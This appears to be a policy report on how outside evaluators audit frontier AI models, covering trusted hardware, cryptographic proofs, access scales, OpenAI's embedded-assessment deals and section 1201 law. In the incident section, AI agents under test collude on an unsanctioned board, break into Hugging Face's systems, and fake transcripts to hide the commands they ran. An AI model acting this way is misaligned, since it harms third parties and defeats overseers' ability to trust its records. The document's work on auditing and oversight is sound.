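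The team tested the design on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model ran on ordinary processors, without a GPU, inside AWS Nitro Enclaves, a trusted execution environment from Amazon. The table compares this setup with the same number of processor cores outside the enclave, and with a GPU.

| | Trusted execution environment | Same number of cores, unprotected | GPU, unprotected |
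|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

In their introduction, Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but the GPU figure in their table is about 48. The 21.7 compares the GPU with an unprotected CPU, so it leaves out the cost of the protection. They expect a version on GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

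The toxicity rates are similar, but they come from about 12, 10 and 13 toxic answers, far too few to show that quantisation left the model's safety unchanged. MMLU accuracy was lower than on the GPU, partly because of the 4-bit weights and partly because of a shorter context. Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the quantised copy as a valid approximation of an audit of the original, but the signed record alone can't establish that.

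### What Double Blind Evals adds

The Llama weights were already public, so the developer risked nothing. The same was true of a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2 and part of a public biology dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops PySyft, the software that coordinated the trial.

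In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reported that the evaluators couldn't see the Gemini model's weights and Google couldn't see the test prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

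*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one party rents the protected machine and can switch it off, but has no other privileges. Each side can upload a mock version of its model or benchmark so that the other can write compatible code. Then both upload the real assets, and nothing runs until both have approved the code.

A developer may want to keep the code that runs its model secret, but an evaluator can't approve hidden code that might copy the questions and send them out. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code, while software checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list. The list would include basic operations, such as adding two arrays, and exclude anything that uses the network.

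The paper also calls for the surrounding software to have a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file, bit for bit, and therefore the same hash. Attestation gives users a hash of what the machine has loaded, and they need the reproducible build to match that hash to the source code. Users can rebuild the software themselves or rely on someone else who has. If the operator has substituted another program, one honest person can expose it by rebuilding the code and publishing the mismatch. The chip's firmware remains closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer for that layer.

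The pilot fell short of this design in three ways. Independent parties couldn't reproduce the operating system builds, because the build process uses private signing keys. The team couldn't run Gemini with open-source components alone, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the list. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

According to Trask and colleagues, a trusted execution environment protects a user as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the company whose model was being tested. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, which protected it much better than an API would have. But the claim that Google couldn't see the prompts still depends partly on trusting Google.

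The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which fitted on a single H100 GPU. Google and its partners described the model as "frontier-class", but the pilot provides little evidence about running a model that needs dozens of GPUs. They published no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety. The legal agreements and code review were more of a difficulty than computing speed, and another developer would presumably face the same work.

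### White-box tests behind the barrier

Both projects ran ordinary prompts. A trusted execution environment can also run tools that read a model's activations, if the developer approves them. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would give evaluators internal signals without the raw weights, and a controlled channel for taking results out.

The controls on that channel matter because activations can reveal weights. If one step of a model multiplies its input by a weight, and an evaluator sees an input of 2 become 0.74, the weight must be 0.37. Real layers mix thousands of numbers, but someone who records enough inputs and outputs of a simple layer can still solve for its weights. Raw activations reveal far more than a summary result such as a probe's overall accuracy, so a developer would want to limit how many of them leave the machine.

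Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tried white-box tools on a much larger model, GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the test, which used eight H200 GPUs and a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies out activations as the model runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma work with Tinfoil, which supplied the protected platform, so they have an interest in a good result.

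Encryption slowed GLM-5.1 by about 7% in normal use and by 33% with the tool attached. The GPU computes at close to full speed in both cases, but its communication with the main processor is encrypted. Normally the GPU replays a recorded sequence of operations for each token, so it needs few instructions from the main processor. The tool can't copy activations during a replay, so it turns recording off, and the two chips exchange many more encrypted messages.

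These percentages don't include the time added by the tool itself. In the detailed timings, which seem to come from another model, a task took 0.445 seconds in normal use without encryption, 1.567 seconds with the tool alone and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and encryption. White-box testing behind encryption took almost five times as long as normal use, mostly because of the tool. That delay is manageable for a few thousand prompts, and McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could reduce it.

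Pour Demain's proposed system covers reading and steering activations, analysing which parts of the model handle each input, and computing gradients with respect to the input. It doesn't include fine-tuning, the method that best exposed sandbagging in the UK institute's game. Trusted hardware doesn't rule this out, but the developer would have to permit it and the machine would need more memory.

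### How trusted hardware can fail

All these systems rely on secrets the manufacturer builds into the chip. If an attacker extracts them, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to certify its chips, a fake machine could produce a convincing attestation. Researchers have also found side channels, in which a program's timing or memory use reveals something about the data it is processing, and attacks that interfere with the hardware while it runs. People with physical access to the machine have more ways to attack it, and one of the parties to an audit may own the machine.

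Manufacturers can fix many of these flaws with new firmware. Because the attestation includes the firmware version, the parties can refuse to use a machine that hasn't been updated. An update can't undo a leak, though. The developer would lose control of the weights for good, and the evaluator would have to write new questions.

Running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers would make the result harder to fake, because an attacker would have to break every system to produce matching results. But each system would also hold a copy of the weights and the audit questions, so breaking any one of them could leak both. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. A developer worried mainly about theft would choose one system, while a regulator worried mainly about cheating might prefer several.

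The software can fail even if the hardware works. An attestation shows which program the machine loaded, but not whether that program is secure, because a program with a security flaw still has a valid hash.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the machine. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, you have two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend hides the balls behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether the friend swapped them. Someone guessing would get 20 rounds right about once in a million attempts. The friend ends up convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

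The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that reveals nothing about the weights. The developer can't later claim that it stood for different weights. The developer then proves statements about the model with the committed weights.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, a system with two parts. In the first, the developer commits to the training data and the final weights, and proves that training on those data produced those weights. In the second, an auditor names a calculation to run on the data or the model, such as a search for training images similar to a photographer's work. The developer runs it, publishes the result and proves that it used the committed files.

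Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds, but producing one is slow. For a small image classifier, proving one training step on one image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. The image-similarity audit on 1,020 flower photographs cost $108. An audit that retrained a film recommender to see how its recommendations would change cost $8,456. The proofs require a simplified form of arithmetic, which reduced accuracy on the three image datasets by less than one percentage point.

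ZKAudit hides the weights but reveals the architecture. It also can't detect tampering with the training data. The developer runs the auditor's calculation and so sees what the auditor is asking, which means the method protects only the developer's privacy.

A company can also use zero-knowledge proofs to prove to a customer that each answer came from the committed model that passed the audit, as *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes. The paper warns that a certificate based on test data the developer already knew may not hold on fresh data. The developer should therefore commit to the model before anyone chooses the test questions.

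*A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) concluded that zero-knowledge proof systems were far from handling the training or use of the largest language models efficiently. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that such proofs of a model's answers were still orders of magnitude slower than their own approach.

### Checking a developer's sums

If the auditor only wants to know how often a model does something, the developer can do most of the testing and the auditor can check a small part of it. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how small that part can be.

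Suppose a developer claims that 2% of a model's answers are harmful. The auditor sets two limits. If the claim is within 0.5 percentage points of the truth, an honest developer should nearly always pass. If it is off by more than 1.5 points, the developer should nearly always fail, whatever it tries. In between, either outcome is acceptable. The difference between the limits is the tolerance gap, *g*, which here is 1 percentage point, or 0.01. Ignoring constants, the number of evaluations each side needs is:

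developer: 1/*g*² = 1/0.0001 = 10,000

auditor: 1/*g* = 1/0.01 = 100

An auditor working alone would need about 10,000 too. Halving the gap would double the auditor's work but quadruple the developer's.

In the simplest version of the method, the auditor needs to recheck only a small random sample of the developer's results. If the developer reports results for 10,000 prompts, it has to lie about at least 100 of them to shift the average by one percentage point. Rechecking 100 results at random then gives the auditor a chance of 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, of finding at least one lie. With 300 checks, the chance rises to about 95%.

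The method works best with synthetic prompts from a public generator. Once the developer has fixed the model, a public random event such as a lottery draw can determine which prompts the generator produces. The developer tests the model on them once, and any number of auditors can each check about 100 results. With data from real users, the auditor still evaluates only about 100 answers but must collect around 10,000 fresh examples and send them to the developer. Couteau and colleagues prove that, in general, no amount of interaction can avoid the need to collect this many examples.

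A result on synthetic prompts may not hold for real ones. If the two sets of prompts differ by up to 1% in total, the rate for all users could be off by one more percentage point. For a group that makes up 5% of the synthetic data, the paper's formula allows an error of up to 50 points in that group's rate.

Disagreement between graders is a bigger obstacle for safety audits. If the auditor and the developer label a share κ of the answers differently, the useful gap shrinks to *g* − 2κ. With *g* at 0.01 and disagreement on 0.25% of answers, the gap falls to 0.005, and the audit needs more evaluations, about 400 by the auditor and 40,000 by the developer. At 0.5% disagreement the gap disappears and the method fails. People judging whether answers are harmful probably disagree more often than that. If they disagreed on 5% of answers, *g* would have to be more than 10 percentage points, which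 is too coarse to tell a harmful-answer rate of 2% from one of 8%. The method works much better for questions with clear right answers.

Couteau and colleagues also assume that the model stays fixed throughout. Their protocol doesn't enforce this, so an auditor would have to combine it with a commitment or trusted hardware.

### Four questions for each approach

The table compares the tests each approach allows, the size of model it has handled, what the parties have to trust and how much of a product it covers.

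| Approach | White-box tests | Largest model tested | What the parties must trust | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | Not in the prototype | 8 billion weights, at 4 bits | Amazon, as maker of the hardware | Weights and model code, and live answers if the service also runs in trusted hardware |
| Double Blind Evals | Not in the pilot | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on one GPU | Google, the chip makers and some uninspected code | The copy inside the test machine |
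| Pour Demain's test | Reading activations; steering and input gradients proposed | About 744 billion weights, on eight GPUs | The chip makers and the platform's software | The copy inside the test machine |
| ZKAudit | In principle any calculation on the weights, at high cost | Small image classifiers and a recommender | Standard cryptography and honest training data | The committed data and weights |
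| Interactive proofs | No | A theoretical result; model size doesn't affect the number of checks | That the model stays fixed and both sides grade alike | An average rate on the chosen prompts |

Trusted hardware is the only one of these approaches that has worked on a very large language model, and it is the most practical for white-box work. But it requires everyone to trust a chip manufacturer, and often a cloud company too.

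Coverage of the deployed product is the weakest point, since a chatbot includes more than its weights. An attestation can cover the system prompt and filters if the developer loads them into the same protected machine and hashes them along with the weights. It can't cover a search engine or a second model running elsewhere. Interactive proofs could cover the whole product as one system, since they require only its answers, but a product that searches the web changes as the web's content changes.

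Even a complete attestation goes out of date with the next update. Changing one line of the system prompt produces a new hash, but the hash doesn't show whether the change matters, so someone has to decide which changes require a new audit. That question didn't arise in the Double Blind Evals pilot because the machine existed only for the test. Gemini users had no way to check whether the model answering them was the one AVERI had examined.

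## What access have outside evaluators been offered, and what have they received?

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access an employee has. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. One of them, the non-profit research lab Transluce, warned in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the access it had negotiated was not comparable to an employee's.

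Evaluators of a closed-weight model need the developer's permission for any access beyond what ordinary customers get. Their agreement with the developer therefore determines which tests are possible, how long they can take and what the public hears about the results. So far, evaluators have mostly received better ways to query a model and more documents about it, but not its weights.

### Structured access

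Structured access means that a developer lets outsiders use its model under controls instead of publishing the weights. Toby Shevlane proposed the idea in 2022, and Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager applied it to outside research in 2023. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) discusses interfaces that give outsiders some grey-box and white-box tools but not the weights. A developer can provide these tools through a research interface or secure remote access, or on its own premises.

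A research interface is an API with extra functions. It might return token probabilities or the activations of one layer, or fine-tune the model on the developer's computers with examples the evaluator supplies. Such an interface could support many internal tests, based on Tlaie and Farrell's 2025 scale of testing techniques. It is also the easiest kind of access to offer to many evaluators at once. But evaluators can use only the functions the developer has built, and some functions leak information. Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, such as the size of its internal layers.

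With secure remote access, evaluators log in to a machine that the developer controls and run their own code alongside the model, so they can run tests that no interface supports. The developer can issue accounts that expire automatically, restrict each person to the information they need, and log every file they open. The developer can also learn the evaluator's methods from these logs, unless the tests run in trusted hardware like that used in the Gemini pilot.

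Evaluators who work on site can read documents the company would never send out, and can ask the engineers to explain them. The company can use reading rooms, escorts and personnel checks to protect its secrets. However, only a few people can work this way at a time, and the company has to find staff to look after them.

Charnock and colleagues infer from companies' voluntary use of outside testing that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks. The inference is weak, because a company could accept a week of API testing and still consider white-box access too risky.

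### Access levels and assurance levels

In January 2026, two groups proposed scales for describing outside scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues' scale describes the access evaluators receive in three levels, AL1 to AL3. They had noticed that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. The table includes their reading of how the levels match the code's wording.

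| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | What it supports | Suggested use | Wording in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Basic assurance and a search for vulnerabilities | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | More targeted tests and better measurement of what the model can do | Significant jumps in capability | "The state of the art" |
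| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Probably the most accurate risk assessments | Step changes in capability, releases that depend on the evaluation, or cases where privacy tools make white-box access practical | "More innovative" |

Their black-box category, AL1, can include reasoning traces, which other classifications treat as grey-box, and a "helpful-only" version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. An evaluator with AL1 access may therefore learn much more than a customer could. Someone who tests only the public product may also face query limits, which can leave too little data for a reliable result.

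Evaluators also need time. Before a release, they have had anywhere from no time to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty tests and rerun those that give surprising results, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers.

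The other scale, from Brundage and colleagues, describes how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. It has four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
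- **AAL-3** continues in this direction, with auditors taking fewer assumptions for granted. It isn't yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything significant. It isn't feasible yet either.

An audit can rank high on one scale and low on the other. An evaluator might have full white-box access to a model and still be unable to check how the company uses it internally. An auditor checking whether staff follow the company's security rules needs interviews and logs but no gradients. Assurance also goes out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

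### How much access an audit needs

More access doesn't help every audit equally. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much model access, data and computing each contribute to an audit's success. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how many of the target model's layers a probe could see, how many queries it could send and how many parameters the probe had. For each combination, they kept the best score any of their probe designs achieved.

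They then looked for different combinations of access and query count that produced the same score. If a probe that uses only outputs but many queries does as well as one that uses several layers but few queries, the auditor can make up for limited access by sending more queries.

One task was to measure a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

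gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

Data and probe size mattered more than model access here. A simple calculation shows why queries are so useful. Imagine a model that approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from the other, a gap of 15 percentage points. With 50 applicants from each group, the standard error of the measured gap is:

√(0.60 × 0.40/50 + 0.45 × 0.55/50) ≈ 0.10

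The standard error is 10 points, so the auditor could easily measure a gap of 5 or 25 points. With 5,000 applicants from each group, it falls to about 1 point, without the auditor having to look inside the model.

Another task was to detect when a developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Detection depended on model access, and activations from the layers nearest the input helped most, perhaps because those layers retain more of the input. A developer willing to swap answers could presumably swap activations too, so in a real audit the auditor would need to get the activations through a trusted channel.

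The remaining task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, while extra queries and larger probes helped modestly. Larger probes still helped with kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, but access to more layers didn't always help.

If a developer refuses to share activations, a fairness auditor can negotiate for more queries instead, but an auditor worried about swapped answers has much less room to compromise. But the fairness and swapped-answer experiments used small classifiers, and "compute" meant only the size of the probe, which is one part of an auditor's costs. The experiments tested no access beyond reading activations, so they don't show what fine-tuning would add. Better probes might also do more with the same access.

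### Testing through an API

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to check safety claims and guard against blind spots. For a June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, with access to the final model, its raw reasoning traces and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its agent software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks.

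METR didn't list weights or activations among the things it received. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, it had black-box access to the model, with more information than a customer would get. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* marks the organization's recent evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships. METR's June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models had no company involvement. Both developers publish weights for many of their models, so evaluators can test those models without negotiating access. But a partnership can provide things that published weights don't, such as access before release and answers from the developer.

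### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation by three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

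The investigators were originally due to be at OpenAI from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August, after they raised questions about how it had put together the data. They returned on 15 and 16 August, when OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts.

The investigators at first thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to many of the others. If the investigation had ended after two days, they might have published that mistake.

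OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, which didn't cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. The main evidence was the message archive and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces. This was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, which were often unreliable.

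The transcripts weren't entirely trustworthy as evidence, because some of the agents under investigation had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. The investigators found successful fakes in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though all the fakes were small in scale.

According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the main model involved. They could read what its agents had done but couldn't rerun the model under changed conditions to test an explanation.

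OpenAI allowed the investigators to describe the general scope and terms of their work, and could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers cannot verify this themselves, but METR had seen what was removed.

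### The pledges to embed evaluators

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September by the research organisation GovAI, describes an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. GovAI argues that such evaluators could study risks that depend on how a company uses its models internally, and that the company could apply stronger security controls to their work than to outside testing.

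GovAI recommends that developers start with assessments of their monitoring of internal AI agents, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and the alignment of their models. It wants these assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate disputes.

The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Anthropic promised independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and that on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same. "Employee-level access" may or may not include the weights. Some employees may run experiments on a model's internals without being allowed to copy its weights, and others may never work with the model directly.

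OpenAI soon added conditions. It named four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable if publication would help an attacker, but it could also delay the release of unfavorable findings.

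In October, METR proposed a way to assess the alignment of unreleased models. According to Mother Jones, the aim was to understand the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. METR thought evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and simulation tools. This access could include white-box work on the company's computers.

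METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also recommends analysing whether a company's internal agents could get away with serious harm and how much AI is speeding up the company's own development of more capable models.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says that what assessors may receive, depending on their needs, includes model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with staff.

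The details suggest that assessors will get outputs from the listed checkpoints, but not the weights they contain. OpenAI says METR will be "sampling" checkpoints, which means collecting their outputs. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes Apollo's access as the ability to query them. Unlike customers, assessors can still compare a model's behaviour at different stages of training.

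| Assessor | What it will examine | Access to models | Weights or internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Queries to selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones | Reasoning traces and rewards from training; the models themselves by query |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, and records of training and testing | Outputs and records |
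| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Raw reasoning traces; its terms don't mention weights |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them and improve alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Yes, analysis of internals with Goodfire's own tools |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will also receive relevant code and datasets. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property,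 but has agreed not to hide data just because it is unfavourable.

METR can set its own priorities, but only within the selected training run and the agreed limits. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's October proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but hadn't settled its scope when OpenAI made the announcement.

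Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. The team will review some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. It can also run some of its own. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. In OpenAI's description of the four assessments, only Goodfire's explicitly includes model internals. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but the arrangement is closer to technical help than to an audit. thezvi compares it to contract work.

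### Who assessors can talk to, and what they can publish

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) includes criticism from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said the four assessors' access was very narrow and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to staff is important because employees can tell outsiders what they have missed.

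OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

Even when an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo first, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. UA.News reports that Apollo can suggest people for the list, but OpenAI chooses who is on it.

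OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who take part. Transluce's terms allow OpenAI to screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues see a real risk that an evaluator who works with several developers could carry one company's know-how to another. But the power to screen staff would also let a company reject a difficult evaluator. Publishing the number of rejections and the reasons for them would help outsiders judge how OpenAI uses that power.

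Mother Jones objected that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and OpenAI denies the allegations. thezvi welcomed the pilots and praised the choice of assessors, but noted that none of the four would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. AAL-2 is meant to add company-wide questions of this kind.

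The rules on publication are more detailed than those for METR's earlier work. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

As an extra restriction, Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or evidence such as a log to publish that. This protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives the company some control over the publication of facts that assessors can't check themselves. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain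 how this limits its conclusions.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to redactions, but can't publish results about internal-only models. If it found that one of OpenAI's tests missed deception by such a model, the public wouldn't learn about it unless the same problem appeared in a released model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can bring access disputes to that committee. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge how far the limits affected the results.

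The limits may affect Apollo's results too. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

### Who pays

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free API credits and used about $400,000 worth. Transluce and its staff aren't taking payment for their pilot either, but OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs and providing devices and a place to work.

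An evaluator that can't work without a company's free computing credits depends on that company, even though the credits aren't income. Few non-profits could afford $400,000 in computing for a six-day investigation. Evaluators also depend on developers for access, since a developer can choose not to invite them back.

METR was unusually open about this pressure. It wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These concerns influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but METR stands by its conclusions.

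According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but an assessor has a potential conflict of interest if its client might want to buy it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait for a set period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. OpenAI's announcement includes protocols on both. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. A shared fund could replace direct payment, but auditors would still depend on access that only the developer can grant.

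### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators.

According to thezvi, the stated reason for dismissing the three employees was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they could discourage other employees from talking to assessors.

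Mikita Balesni, another of the three researchers, said that in the week he left OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. After the November announcement, Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase.

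Both accounts could be true. The researchers may have broken the company's rules on sharing information, and the company may also be offering assessors less than it promised. Either way, an employee who knows about a safety problem but isn't on the approved list has to consider, before contacting Apollo, that OpenAI will hear about the approach before any real conversation takes place and that it recently dismissed three people over what they told outsiders.

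## What does the law forbid evaluators to do, and what must developers let them see?

An evaluator who has no agreement with a developer can still test its hosted model as an ordinary customer, or buy a phone and examine the model stored on it. In the United States, the main legal risk for a customer is breaching the developer's terms of service. Someone who breaks the encryption on a phone's model may also violate section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that protects the digital locks on copyrighted works. European law gives people who acquire software some rights to study it, and it lets regulators demand access to general-purpose models. Neither rule clearly entitles an independent researcher to readable weights.

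### How section 1201 applies to a model file

Section 1201 prohibits people from circumventing a "technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives the statutory definitions of the two key terms:

- Circumventing a measure means decrypting an encrypted work, descrambling a scrambled one, or getting past or disabling the measure in some other way, without the copyright owner's authority.
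- A measure effectively controls access if, in its normal operation, people need to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work.

Suppose a researcher buys a phone, finds a decryption key in an app's memory and uses it to decrypt the app's model. The encryption probably counts as an effective control, because the key is information that the app applies with the copyright owner's authority. The researcher has no such authority, and the definition of circumvention explicitly includes decryption. Buying the phone doesn't give the researcher the copyright owner's permission.

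A case against this researcher would be weakest on whether the file contains a copyrighted work. The Copyright Office noted in 2024 that nobody had conclusively determined whether copyright protects generative AI models. Training software sets the weights, so a court might decide that they have no human author. If so, decrypting a file that holds only weights might not violate section 1201. But many packages also contain program code, and the Office thought copyright likely protects at least some of the programs in an AI system. The researcher can't be sure what an encrypted package contains before decrypting it.

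A compiled engine that isn't encrypted doesn't obviously have a measure controlling access to it. Its layout may be undocumented and hard to read, but anyone with the right hardware and software can load it without a key. The same reasoning would apply to the unencrypted TensorFlow Lite models that Zhou and colleagues converted to a research format. The licence for the file, or for the software that runs it, may still forbid the conversion.

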